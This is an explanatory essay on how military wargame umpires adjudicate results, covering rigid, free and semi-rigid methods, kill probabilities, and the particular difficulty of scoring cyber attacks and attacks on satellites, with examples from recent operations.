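# Adjudicating cyber, space and other emerging technologies in military wargames, and what carries over to advanced AI

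## How wargames decide what an action achieves

A wargame is an exercise in which people make opposing decisions in a fictional conflict and face the consequences, without moving any real forces. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and to examine plans and weapons that they cannot try out in peacetime. People called umpires decide what each order achieves, such as whether a missile hits, a convoy gets through or the other side notices. Wargamers call this adjudication. Umpires can often look up the odds for a missile, but there is little or nothing to look up for a cyber attack, an attack on a satellite or a weapon that nobody has yet used in war, and wargamers disagree about what to do instead. Anyone who wants to include advanced AI in a wargame has the same problem.

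*Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a US Naval War College textbook, defines a wargame as a simulation of selected aspects of a conflict that follows predetermined rules, data and procedures. In *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, Turnitsa (2016) prefers a definition by the wargame designer Peter Perla, which centres on how players' decisions affect the flow of events and how events affect their next decisions. Adjudication links decisions to events. The ruling on one move creates the situation in which players make their next choice, so a bad early ruling can change the course of the whole game. Jux and Morris (2026) warn in *Wargaming the Complex Battlespace* that adjudication rules and player behaviour can produce vastly different results from the same scenario.

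### One turn, from orders to report

The players sit in groups called cells, usually a Blue cell for the home side and a Red cell for the opponent. A third group, the white cell, runs the game and plays everyone the players do not, such as higher headquarters, subordinate units and other countries. The white cell often includes the umpires, though large games may keep them separate. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises talks that working wargamers gave at a Naval War College meeting in February 2022. One speaker, Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's war gaming department, described adjudication as applying rules and managing information, meaning what happened and who knows it.

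A turn, or move, represents a stretch of game time, which may be minutes in a tactical game or weeks in a strategic one. The players study their situation and write orders. The umpires collect every side's orders, sort them by type and put them in time sequence, because an aircraft that takes off at dawn can only find ships that are still there at dawn. They then look for where opposing orders interact, and rule in each case on whether one side detected the other, whether they fought, and what each lost.

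The players then receive a situation report, which covers only what their own headquarters would plausibly know, and they plan their next move from it. A commander whose submarine has sunk, for example, might learn only that it has stopped answering the radio.

Umpires also decide whether and when orders can be carried out. In McHugh's example, if the rules give sixteen hours for building a bridge, the umpire does not let tanks cross before then, and if no rule covers bridges, the umpire estimates a time. Once a game covers more than a day or so of fighting, umpires also need to rule on supply, refuelling and the arrival of replacements, which are easy to forget.

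Umpires do all of this under time pressure. Burns and colleagues report Pellegrino's account of a typical five-day game, in which briefings fill most of the first day and closing discussions fill the last. The three days between have two moves each, which gives the umpires about two hours per move, and running over delays the next move. In a large game called Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 separate orders per move, so two hours would allow about ten seconds per order. Sorting and sequencing can take up to a third of the time in games of that kind, which would leave about seven seconds per order.

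A team of umpires shares the work and rules on many orders together, so no single umpire works at that pace. The players received 214 items of feedback on the 683 orders. But the umpires have no time to research any one order, so whatever they need to know about a weapon has to be in a table or in somebody's head before the move begins. The Navy Warfare Development Command plays some slower games by email, with two weeks for the players to write a move and two more for the umpires to rule on it.

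### Rigid, free and semi-rigid adjudication

McHugh traces the main methods of adjudication to nineteenth-century Prussia. In 1824 Lieutenant von Reisswitz of the Guard Artillery produced a game played on a large-scale map. Each move represented two minutes, units appeared on the map only when the enemy could see them, and dice decided the losses. This is rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules settle every result. Reisswitz's casualty rates seem to have come from theory, as nobody had compiled figures from experience. Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71 supplied some figures, but also left a generation of combat-experienced officers who were impatient with long rulebooks.

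In 1875 Lieutenant Meckel suggested that the director of a game should be free of some of the rules but should follow the rules when assessing the effects of fire. A year later General von Verdy du Vernois proposed a game "without rules, tables of losses, or dice". He gave the umpire a few figures on marching speeds and the space that troops occupy, and left the rest to the umpire's judgement. Verdy's method is free adjudication, while Meckel's compromise is a form of what wargamers now call semi-rigid adjudication, in which an umpire may overrule the rules.

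McHugh showed the difference with a single torpedo. A submarine commander manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires at a destroyer.

- Under free adjudication the umpire admires the approach (and is perhaps an old submariner) and rules a hit.
- Under rigid adjudication the umpire finds that the torpedo has an 80 per cent chance of hitting and makes a success roll, which is a die roll or random number that decides whether an action works. If the roll comes up a miss, it is a miss.
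- Under semi-rigid adjudication the director may accept that miss. Or he may award the hit anyway, because the commander did well, or because the game will be better with the destroyer sunk.

That last reason, which has nothing to do with torpedoes, may be a good one in a training game, where the point is to give the players something worth deciding. But it would make the result unreliable if the game were meant to find out whether submarines can reach destroyers.

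Rigid rules limit the umpire's bias and let players and critics check how a result was reached. But they cover only what their writers thought of, and they are slow to apply by hand. Before the Second World War, three minutes of a tactical naval game could take more than thirty minutes to evaluate. Computers have since removed much of that delay. Free adjudication is fast and can handle surprises, provided that someone present has the experience to judge.

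American officers of the 1870s and 1880s doubted that they had umpires with wide experience of war. Small garrisons could not supply them, so Major Livermore built his *American Kriegsspiel* of 1879 on detailed tables. Major Raymond, whom McHugh quotes, objected more fundamentally that anyone who has directed a few games is following rules anyway, rules he has formed without always noticing. The choice was therefore between rules that others had tested and criticised and rules that one man made up as he went along. Pellegrino argued much the same in 2022, saying that experts rule from an internal rule set built out of their own careers, and that careers differ. The argument is good, but Livermore's tables did not vindicate it in practice. They were slower to use than he had hoped, and in his second edition he warned umpires not to work through every computation.

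Wargames today vary in how much they rely on rules and how much on expert judgement. Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College research programme that games a naval war in the Pacific, uses semi-rigid adjudication with tables drawn from exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and its own earlier games. The college's big analytic games rely on experts. *War Gamers' Handbook*, the college's manual by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, explains that games about whole campaigns or national strategy depend more on professional judgement than on prescriptive rules.

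Adjudication can also be closed or open. In closed adjudication, the umpires decide out of the players' sight and send back results. In open adjudication, both sides sit in the room and settle the outcome between them in a discussion led by a facilitator. (Closed adjudication is different from a "closed game," in which each side gets only the information it would realistically have.) Pellegrino says players usually dislike the reports they receive and suspect that the umpires do not know what they are doing. Open adjudication helps with this by letting players hear the reasoning, but it makes secrecy difficult, because two sides can hardly argue over whether a hidden submarine was found without one of them learning that it was there.

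### Four missiles

Suppose a destroyer fires four missiles, one at each of four incoming bombers. To rule on the result, the umpire needs a probability of kill, the chance that one shot from a given weapon destroys a given target. Such numbers can come from tests. In McHugh's illustration, a gun fires 846 times at a target at a set range and hits it 423 times, so its chance of a hit with one shot is 423/846, or 0.5. Suppose the missile's table also shows 0.5 at the bombers' range.

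The umpire can now go one of two ways. Using the average, four shots at 0.5 bring down two bombers, and the same salvo under the same conditions will always bring down two. Using success rolls, the umpire in effect tosses four coins:

| Bombers destroyed | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

Two is the most likely result, but it comes up less than half the time, and every bomber gets through in one salvo out of sixteen. McHugh advised using averages when a game will run only once or a few times, so that an unusual roll does not mislead everyone, and using dice rolls when it will run often enough to show the range of results.

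The umpire still has to know what the 0.5 includes. If it leaves out missiles that fail to launch, and half of them do, the true figure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the salvo brings down one bomber on average. If the destroyer had fired all four missiles at a single bomber, counting launch failures would lower the chance of destroying it from 94 per cent to 68 per cent.

Tables can include more outcomes than hit or miss. *Adjudication*, opanalytics.ca's notes for a 2020 Australian Defence Force course, gives an example in which a target has a 12 per cent chance of total destruction, 9 per cent of losing its mobility, 14 per cent of losing its firepower and 65 per cent of staying in action. The umpire draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.18321, which falls between 0.12 and 0.21, so the target loses its mobility. In the United States, a joint technical group on munitions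 effectiveness supplies the data and formulas for such rulings, and planners also use its products to choose weapons for real strikes.

Even test results require judgement. Test crews may be better trained than wartime ones, and nobody shoots back on a test range. In 1908 an American officer was already complaining that target practice gave people exaggerated ideas of what firearms could do. Analysts therefore reduce the figures, and although they argue about how much, they at least start from a measurement.

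### How exact a ruling has to be

Not every game needs a number as good as the missile's. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tries out new ideas and equipment for the US Marines, sorts its games by purpose and sets the standard of adjudication accordingly. Phil Dupree, a retired Navy captain, presented the scheme in a talk that Burns and colleagues summarise. In the table, "capability" means the equipment or unit, and "concept" means the way of using it.

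| Purpose | Capability and concept | What the players do | What comes out | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Both unknown | Discuss | Observations | Illustrative: a plausible result is enough |
| Explore | Both vary | Propose ideas | A hypothesis | Illustrative |
| Research | One varies, the other stays fixed | Play repeatedly | A theory | Comparative: good enough to tell two versions apart |
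| Test | Both fixed | Decide | A recommendation | Granular: exact and quantified |

The laboratory's Littoral Maneuver was a discover game about how Marines could operate along coasts. The players put together light, medium and heavy craft and compared their strengths against a live opponent. Ender's Rise was a research game about how a new coastal unit, the Marine Littoral Regiment, could move and survive within the enemy's reach. The team needed a measure of how well Red understood where Blue was and what Blue was doing. None existed, so the team invented a "Q-score" and judged each of Red's attacks by it. The laboratory rarely runs test games and prefers to give questions that need exact answers to modellers and experimenters.

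Dupree calls the scheme imperfect, but it reduces the problem. A plausible guess about a new weapon's effects is good enough for a group exploring what the weapon might be used for, but it is hard to accept in a research game. If the umpires guess that version A works better than version B, A will tend to win, and the sponsor will receive the umpires' guess as if it were a finding.

For weapons without data, McHugh proposed in 1966 questioning experienced people and turning their educated guesses into numbers. Pellegrino doubts that such experience exists even for conventional war at sea, where hardly anyone now serving could claim to know from practice how to beat off a raid by twenty bombers. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods give unreliable results on novel problems with little experience or data behind them, such as information warfare, partly because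 umpires act as dominant players while everyone assumes they are impartial. Cyber attacks have no agreed table like the one for the missile, but when players order an attack to shut down a port's computers, the umpire must still give them a result before the next move starts.

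## Why cyber effects are hard to adjudicate

The umpire who ruled on the four missiles could rely on air and water behaving in battle much as they do on a test range, and on a hit rate measured over many earlier firings. Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter, who worked on cyber games at the Naval War College, argue in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) that an umpire ruling on a cyber attack can rely on neither.

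Cyberspace consists of hardware, software and the habits of the people who use them, all of which keep changing. The designer of a naval game can assume that the ocean works as it did last time, but in a cyber game a software update can remove the weakness an attack relies on, and a new supplier can introduce another. Kollars and Schechter saw this between two runs of the college's Critical Infrastructure game, in 2017 and 2019. *Wargaming Cyber Security* (Schechter, 2020) describes the game's purpose as finding the point at which attacks on American infrastructure become a matter of national security. In less than two years the financial sector had taken up cloud computing, which means renting computing power from outside providers instead of running one's own machines. Other sectors had also changed their software and organisations, each at its own pace, and a change in one affected the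 rest. Kollars and Schechter allow that the move to the cloud may have been a passing trend, but a table of attacks on banks written for the 2017 game would still have been suspect by 2019.

The terrain can also change during a war. Curry's *Playing the Future* (2026) describes how Microsoft and others helped Ukraine move critical government systems to the cloud in 2022. Before the move, Russia could have crippled the government by striking a handful of data centres. An umpire ruling on such a strike would have needed to know how much of the move was complete that week.

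Knowledge of the tools is also scattered. Security firms hold detailed records of attacks on their own clients. The US Defense Department keeps its data in compartmented programmes, known only to people admitted to them by name. Hackers keep what they know to themselves because they can sell it. Defenders share some information. Companies in the same industry exchange warnings, and the research organisation MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. But data on offensive tools are scant, so there is no agreed database of cyber weapons and their effects, and Kollars and Schechter did not expect one soon.

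They seem to have been right. In the 2026 conference paper *Wargaming Design for Cyber Warfare*, Wang still finds no agreed measure of cyber effects. Curry, who has run cyber games for more than a decade, adds that historians have not yet written the kind of studies of cyber campaigns that exist for conventional wars.

### One attack on an air-defence network

Suppose Blue orders a cyber attack to blind Red's air-defence network while Blue's bombers fly through. A comparable real case is Operation Midnight Hammer, in which American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Several unnamed US officials later said the American military had also used a cyber attack to disrupt Iran's air-defence missiles, according to The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026).

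**Gaining access.** Blue needs a way into Red's network. The officials told The Record that the operators had avoided the harder job of breaking into systems at the fortified sites and had instead targeted an "aim point" on a connected military system. This could be a router, a server or some other device, but nobody would say which. To rule on Blue's order, an umpire needs to know whether Red's network has such a weak point and whether Blue has found it. Red presumably does not know about the weak point, or it would have fixed it, and Blue will not disclose it.

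The umpire also needs to know how long the search takes. Curry reports that players are generally too optimistic about how quickly they can produce new cyber weapons in wartime. Getting into a well-run network can take months, and some attempts never succeed. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Bond of the US Air Force staff points out in INFORMS's *Wargaming Cybersecurity* (2018) that if a cyber action takes weeks and the game covers only days, playing it out makes no sense. In a short game, somebody has to decide before the first move whether Blue is already inside the network, and that decision may largely determine the result.

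An implant, meaning software that Blue has hidden in the network, has to survive until the bombers arrive. In 2007 Syrian radars reportedly stopped working during an Israeli air strike, and some accounts credit a hidden "kill switch". Curry notes that a routine software update could have removed it without anyone in Syria suspecting it was there. An implant is less likely to survive once fighting starts, because defenders fix known flaws, change passwords, restrict traffic and search for intruders. To judge whether the implant has survived, the umpire would need Red's maintenance schedule and some idea of how well its staff search. Even Blue may not know whether the implant is still there until it sends the command.

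**Triggering the effect.** The tool then has to work on a system where Blue may never have been able to test it. According to Curry, the malware in one attack on Ukraine's power grid was meant to disable safety systems, so that equipment would be destroyed when operators restored power. It contained the wrong network addresses, and that part of the attack failed.

Even when a cyber tool works, the umpire may still have to decide what effect it has. Red's radars might shut down, show false aircraft or lose contact with the missile crews, and crews who have lost contact might still fire on their own. The officials said that the Iranian operation "helped" to prevent launches. An umpire would want to know how many launches it helped to prevent, but there is no public figure.

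It is hard to judge how long a cyber effect will last. Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, calls cyber attacks reversible and therefore temporary in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), but temporary can mean minutes or months. After an American attack in June 2019 wiped an Iranian military database, JNS relayed officials' statements that Iran was still trying to recover data and restart systems. How long an effect needs to last depends on the rest of the plan. American forces hit all three nuclear sites in less than half an hour, so blinding the defenders for that long could have been enough. In a game where one move represents a day, a half-hour effect is decisive if the players timed their bombers to it and worthless if they didn't. The umpire would also need to know how quickly Red's technicians can find the fault and restart the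 system, and may have only repair times from other networks as a guide.

**Spillover.** The device that carries radar data may carry other traffic too. *Cyber Wargaming* (Gomez and Whyte, 2020) divides cyberspace into three layers: physical equipment, the protocols that let machines process signals, and the information that people read. Damage to the equipment affects both layers above it, while tampering with a protocol can put false information on a screen even though the equipment is running normally. To predict what will fail next, the umpire would need a map of everything that depends on the device, and Red may not have one either.

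**Discovery and attribution.** Umpires also decide whether players discover a cyber attack and whether they learn who launched it. When Red's screens go blank, its commander may not know whether the cause is a fault, jamming or a cyber attack. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* recounts that Venezuela's government blamed the United States for a huge blackout in 2019, while most experts blamed decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

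Even if Red found the implant early, it might not know who planted it or why. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that states often cannot tell whether an intruder is spying, preparing for a later war, making a threat or about to attack. Identifying the intruder is also hard, since state hackers sometimes pose as independent activists. So the umpire has to judge how good Red's investigators are and how long they would take, and states have little reason to publish that information.

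The effect of a cyber attack also depends on what the players choose to look for. In a 2025 game that Curry describes, North Korea hinted that it could do little more than flood networks with traffic. South Korea and Japan could have searched their military servers and, with a successful die roll, found the malware already hidden there. They did not search, and North Korea gained a short-term military advantage while the two countries cleaned and restarted the machines.

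**A cyber tool may work only once**, because the victim can study it and fix the vulnerability it exploited, whereas an artillery shell works as well on the hundredth day of a war as on the first. A working group quoted by INFORMS treats this as one of the main differences between cyber and conventional weapons. Curry compares an attacker's tools to a hand of cards that shrinks during the war, because defenders make some tools useless before they are used and new ones arrive slowly. This gives players a reason to attack early.

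To rule on the next attack, the umpire needs to know whether Red worked out how the last one worked, how quickly the fix reached Red's other radars, and whether any of Blue's remaining tools rely on the same flaw. Wang suggests changing the strength of each tool during play and letting either side ask for a ruling between the scheduled ones. That would help with timing, but someone would still have to set the strength values.

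### Evidence from recent wars

Cyber attacks have become a routine part of American operations, but the record of them has so far done little to fill these gaps, because it consists mostly of claims of success that outsiders cannot check.

The raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, is a good example. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, American officials told the *New York Times* that cyber attacks had cut the city's power and disrupted its air-defence radars. But CyberScoop found videos and photographs of bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three substations. The grid experts it consulted thought this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan systems engineer said the affected areas had lost power for a couple of hours, which also fits physical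 damage better than a cyber attack. Several of the experts still thought it possible that a cyber attack had cut power briefly before the missiles arrived.

The effect on Venezuela's radars is no easier to score. According to an Airwars analysis, Venezuela had left its air defences undisguised and in the open, and electronic warfare "and possibly cyber" had badly degraded its command. Anyone compiling an adjudication table from the Caracas operation would have to decide how much of the result to credit to bullets, jamming, poor camouflage and cyber attack, and there is not enough public evidence to do so.

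The same problem arises on a larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks". He attributed this result to both kinds of operation together and gave no measure of what either contributed.

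About four hours into the attack, Iran's internet went down across the country. The Iranian government seems to have shut it down, though the outage might look like the result of a highly successful cyberattack. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* describes the shutdown as largely an escalation of one the government had imposed in January during protests.

Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, concludes that American and Israeli dominance in cyberspace brought large benefits, but only for a few hours. Israel had built up intelligence on Tehran over years, including access to nearly all the city's traffic cameras. Israeli sources said that such information became less useful once bombs fell and people abandoned their routines. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* describes a similar pattern in Venezuela and Ukraine, where cyber effects mattered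 most at the start, but leaves open whether Iran will fit it. The report also cautions that the successes claimed by hackers on Iran's side were largely self-reported.

A lack of attacks is just as hard to interpret. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* suggests several reasons the Iranian state's own hackers were relatively quiet early in the war. Air strikes may have destroyed their equipment or killed their leaders, the government's internet shutdown may have cut them off, or American and Israeli hackers may have disabled their systems. Only the last would count as a cyber success.

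The public record also probably makes cyber attacks look more effective than they are. After the June 2025 strike, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that many parts of the Defense Department would want a share in such a high-profile operation to prove their value. Its outside experts had no inside knowledge and could only describe what Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, might have done. Failed attacks are less likely to be made public. McHugh could work out his gun's odds of hitting because he had counts of both hits and shots, but for cyber attacks the public has only a few claimed successes and no count of the attempts.

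The recent cases give umpires some reason to think that a well-prepared attacker can briefly disrupt a weaker opponent's defences at the start of an operation. They do not show how likely such an attack is to succeed, and they may not apply to a stronger opponent. Erica Lonergan, a cyber policy specialist who regards Iran and Venezuela as close to ideal cases for such attacks, told The Record that she would not generalise from them to a war with China.

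### How the gaps damage a game

The difficulty starts with the scenario, because designers cannot represent the whole of cyberspace and have to leave parts out. Kollars and Schechter warn that they may leave out something that would have changed the game. If the scenario is vague about what cyberspace includes, players fill it in for themselves. One may think of crime, another of propaganda and a third of warfare, and each will try different things. Kollars and Schechter think games about national strategy are safer than games about a city or a single company, because the main agencies and industries are fairly stable at the national level.

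Players accept a missile's range because they know somebody measured it, but without similar data they have no such reason to trust a figure for malware. If the figure is too high, players become overconfident in cyber attacks, and if it is too low, they stop using them. Many designers rely on experts in the white cell to supply the missing figures. In the experience of Kollars and Schechter, those experts either go unused or have to make up data on the spot.

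Experts may not understand one another. A bank's security chief, a military operator and an experienced wargamer use different vocabularies and know different parts of the subject, and few people understand all of it. The umpire probably specializes in one part too. Players who know little about cyber weapons have misconceptions of their own, and Curry found that some imagined the weapons sitting in a digital warehouse for years, ready for use. A game that lets players order any attack at any moment would reinforce that belief. Schechter has a similar worry about games in which cyber attacks are always catastrophically effective.

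### The case for keeping cyber simple

Some wargamers think games are poorly suited to working out the effects of cyber attacks. Ed McGrady, who long headed the wargaming group at the Center for Naval Analyses, told INFORMS that whether a missile hits is an engineering question, and that players and umpires lack the technical knowledge to work out what a cyber attack would do. He would leave that question to engineers and have the game assume that the attack succeeds, then examine the response. Harding and Dickson's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* describes similar games, in which American policymakers are placed in the middle of a cyber crisis and have to decide what to do.

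Schechter agrees that the subject of a cyber wargame is human decisions, and he does not count exercises in which technicians attack and defend real networks as wargames. He and Kollars think that leaving out technical detail gives nervous players the confidence to take part and gives experts less to argue about. The British military's Rapid Campaign Analysis Tool leaves out most of this detail, and a player can disable an air-defence radar by spending three "cyber points".

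Tantalus, the game that Booth and Reddie describe, measures whether threats change players' decisions, so it doesn't need to simulate how a piece of malware would behave on a particular network. Players choose an action, hear any threats from the other players, and may then change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack.

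This is a good answer for many games, but even a simple rule affects the decisions being studied. Players in Tantalus weigh a threat against what they expect to gain, and they might be less willing to give up a cyber attack if the game made such attacks more powerful. If spending three points always blinds a radar, players will learn to do it before every air raid. A game about what Red's government does after its radars fail can start with the radars already off. But a game about whether Blue should risk its bombers on the cyber attack working has to include the chance that the radars stay on, because the answer depends on it.

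## Why attacks on satellites are hard to adjudicate

When a player attacks a satellite, the umpire can use a computer to predict its orbit, because the laws of motion don't change. It is much harder to work out how the loss affects the ships, aircraft and missile crews that were using the satellite.

At the Naval War College meeting in 2022, Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, said that one of the biggest problems wargamers now have is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding and tracking the other side. Burns and colleagues quote his example: "what are the operational and tactical effects of taking down a satellite constellation?" A constellation is a group of satellites that do one job together. Craig Koerner, whose Halsey Alfa games have tables for missiles, told the same meeting that the results of shots are fairly easy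 to evaluate but the effects of ISR are not.

### Whether the satellite survives

Suppose Red fires a missile at one of Blue's imaging satellites. The umpire can compute when the satellite will be in range, whether Red's radar will have a line of sight to it and, less exactly, which other orbits the debris will cross. Some games already show players where real satellites are.

The umpire can also check whether a satellite is able to dodge. *More Space Wargames, Please* (Bilsborough 2020) points out that a straight line between two points in orbit is rarely the route that uses the least fuel, so players have to trade fuel against time. Almost all satellites are unable to refuel, so each dodge shortens the satellite's life. An umpire can track its fuel much as he would a tank's.

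Adjudicators also need a probability of kill for Red's missile, as they would for any other weapon, and physics alone can't provide it. They have to estimate it from a few tests and from secret data on counterspace weapons, because no two countries have yet fought a sustained battle in space. Burdette (2025), a political scientist at RAND, distinguishes between destroying one satellite and disabling a constellation, which may have hundreds or thousands of satellites. To disable a constellation, Red needs weapons that suit the targets, enough of them, and time to use them before the battle on Earth is over.

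Orbits may also become less predictable. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, argues that a satellite in a static orbit fights from "an easily targeted, fixed position" (reported by Conn of the Space Foundation). In 2026 his command held Apollo Maneuvers, its first exercise in manoeuvring real spacecraft under simulated attack. According to *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (2026), it is unclear which or how many satellites took part. If Blue's satellites manoeuvre, Red will find them harder to hit, but the umpire will have to recalculate when each one next passes over the battle.

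### From a lost satellite to a missed shot

In games about ships and aircraft, umpires often treat attacks on satellites very generally. Bilsborough writes that if Blue seems to have lost some of its communications satellites, an umpire might just make strikes on moving targets slightly harder. He objects that a shooter either has good enough targeting data at a given moment or does not.

A small example with imaging satellites shows what a general penalty leaves out. All of its numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

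- Twelve satellites pass over the same stretch of sea, 30 minutes apart, and each comes round again after six hours. (Real passes are less regular.)
- A picture takes 10 minutes to reach a Blue bomber, and the bomber's missile takes 20 minutes to fly.
- Red's ship sails at 20 knots in a direction that Blue cannot predict.
- The missile's own sensor will find the ship if it is within 20 nautical miles of the aim point.

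The ship covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so the picture must be no more than 60 minutes old when the missile arrives. Delivering the picture and flying the missile take 30 of those minutes, which leaves the bomber 30 minutes to fire. With all twelve satellites working, a new picture arrives just as the old one expires, so the bomber can fire at any time.

Now Red destroys six of the twelve satellites. If it destroys every second one, a picture comes only once an hour. A bomber that reaches its launch point 45 minutes after the last picture will be shooting at a position that is 75 minutes old when the missile arrives. The ship may be 25 nautical miles away by then, in which case the missile will miss.

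Red could instead destroy six satellites in a row:

| Satellites destroyed | Gap between pictures | When the bomber can fire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | At any time |
| Every second one | 60 minutes | 30 minutes in every hour |
| Six in a row | 30 minutes, then one gap of 3.5 hours | Three hours in every six |

In both cases, a bomber arriving at a random moment has a 50 per cent chance of having a usable position. An umpire who halved Blue's chances would get the average right but miss most of what matters to the players. Blue never waits more than half an hour after the first attack, whereas the second gives Red three hours to move its ships unseen, which Red's commander will use if he has worked out the timetable.

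The effect of losing satellites also depends on what else Blue can use to find its targets. Burdette examines a war in which China invades Taiwan and the United States tries to sink the troop ships. He thinks the United States could lose half its imaging satellites and still get regular pictures from the rest. Aircraft, submarines, undersea sensors and Taiwanese spotters on the coast would be looking for the ships too, and a submarine can find a ship with its own sonar and sink it without outside help. The transports would also have to spend at least twelve hours in port between crossings, at naval bases whose locations are known. The United States could aim missiles at the piers without a fresh picture, although it would still want one to see whether a ship was there.

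Burdette adds that the United States might run short of long-range missiles before it ran short of targets. In the example, if Blue had only enough missiles for one raid a day, it could time the raid for a half-hour when satellite coverage was good and lose nothing by having half as many satellites.

American forces would depend on satellites most when hunting mobile missile launchers in mainland China, since the main alternative is to fly aircraft over Chinese air defences. But the hunt might fail even with every satellite working. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States had no confirmed kills of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Blue's chance of success may therefore be close to zero even before an umpire reduces it for lost satellites.

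These are good reasons to doubt that losing satellites would cripple Blue, but they give the umpire more to rule on. A patrol aircraft can replace a satellite only if it survives, and Burdette thinks that has become less likely. The United States had 24 times as many fourth-generation fighters as China in 2004, but only 1.5 times as many in 2024. So the ruling on the satellites depends on how the air battle is going. It also depends on the weather and the time of day, because cloud and darkness can hide a ship from an ordinary camera but not from an imaging radar. Even a clear picture doesn't help if a busy headquarters overlooks the ship in it, and Koerner said that nobody really knows how to model that.

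Umpires who have not prepared for players' questions about satellites may refuse to answer them. Bilsborough has heard umpires reply, "This isn't a space game."

### What two Schriever games assumed

The US military has run large wargames about war in space, called Schriever, since 1998, and Space Systems Command (2024), the Space Force's buying arm, described plans for a seventeenth game in 2025. The games are mostly classified, but some details of the 2010 game are public because officers who took part later wrote and spoke about it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame* (2011) collects their accounts.

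About 600 people played the four-day game, which was set in 2022. Red was an unnamed country with space forces as good as America's. After a clash with one of America's allies, Red knocked out the ally's space and cyber systems, then attacked American ones before the United States could use them. Red struck with little warning, and Blue decided slowly and could replace few of the satellites it lost. Blue's space forces were still badly weakened after the fighting ended.

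Red's speed in the game was largely an assumption. Colonel Roger Vincent, whose centre ran the game, explained that a much smaller group made Red's decisions and had a clear idea in advance of what would trigger them. The designers modelled Blue on the real American government, with many more people to consult. Blue's trouble in replacing satellites was probably an assumption too, since players cannot discover how many spare satellites and rockets a country will have in twelve years' time. The result therefore does not show that China would win the opening round of a space war.

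The players' response to those assumptions is better evidence. Several Air Force officers wrote that military leaders and the National Security Council found it difficult to "appreciate and predict the full impact" of the attacks. At one point Blue understood the state of Red's command system better than that of its own. The players were struggling with the question Sepinsky would ask twelve years later. The magazine's article does not explain how the umpires decided what the losses did to Blue's ships and aircraft.

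An international version in 2012 had a related problem. In its scenario, set in 2023, a force from nine NATO countries and Australia faced terrorists, pirates and their backers off the Horn of Africa. Red attacked individual satellites and other systems, and the players assumed that another country's system could replace each loss one for one. JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for the study of air and space power, later said that this assumption "requires validation".

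The comment matters because the assumption removes most of the damage before anyone has ruled on it. In the bomber example, suppose an ally's satellite passes overhead at the same times as the one Blue has lost, but its pictures go through the ally's headquarters and take 45 minutes to reach the bomber instead of 10. Add 20 minutes for the missile's flight, and every picture is at least 65 minutes old when the missile arrives. The allied satellite looks like a perfect replacement on a list of equipment but does not help the bomber. To rule properly, the umpire would need to know whether the two countries' machines can exchange data, whether their procedures match and whether their staffs have practised together. JAPCC warned readers not to assume the real alliance could do what the players had done.

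### Jamming, companies and warning

Red can attack a satellite without destroying it. It can jam the satellite's signals, dazzle its camera with a laser or break into its computers, and the satellite may work normally again once the attack stops. Such attacks can still harm Blue more than destroying satellites would. If Red's jamming delayed each picture in the example by 25 minutes, all twelve satellites would survive, but the bomber could fire for only 5 minutes in every 30, which is worse for Blue than losing half the constellation.

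As with a cyber attack, Blue may not know that anyone has attacked it. Lieutenant General Larry James, who played in Schriever 2010, noted that a solar storm can disrupt satellites too, and that without the right sensor nobody can rule out an enemy attack. In Secure World Foundation's *Space Crisis Dynamics and Uncertainty TTX* (2017), a discussion game about a space crisis, a solar storm affects some satellites while Red jams the commercial links that carry pictures from another country's drones. That country's forces, perhaps unable to see who is on the ground, hit Blue's military advisers in an airstrike. The designers wrote the whole chain from jamming to deaths into the scenario, so no umpire had to decide whether it would happen.

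Private companies now own many of the satellites that armed forces use, and a company can withdraw from a war. *Wargaming Reliance on Commercial Space Partners* (Smithson, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine officer, lists ways Red could make one do so. Red could close its own market to the company, buy up the capacity Blue wants to rent, or threaten satellites that the company could not afford to replace. Commercial satellites rarely carry defences, because the extra weight costs money and most customers don't need them. If Red makes its threat in private, the umpire has to decide whether Blue learns why its supplier has stopped answering.

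On the other hand, Blue has many suppliers. A company registered in a third country may sell it the same pictures, and Red could hardly cut Blue off from all of them without harming businesses around the world. Red can buy the pictures too. A study by the think tank CSBA, reported by SpaceNews, found that commercial imaging satellites could support military operations for the price of a subscription. Smithson tried adding commercial satellites to Assassin's Mace, a Marine Corps game that has a card called "Degrade ISR". He concluded that many of his proposals would not fit easily into an existing game unless its designers first rebuilt how it handled space.

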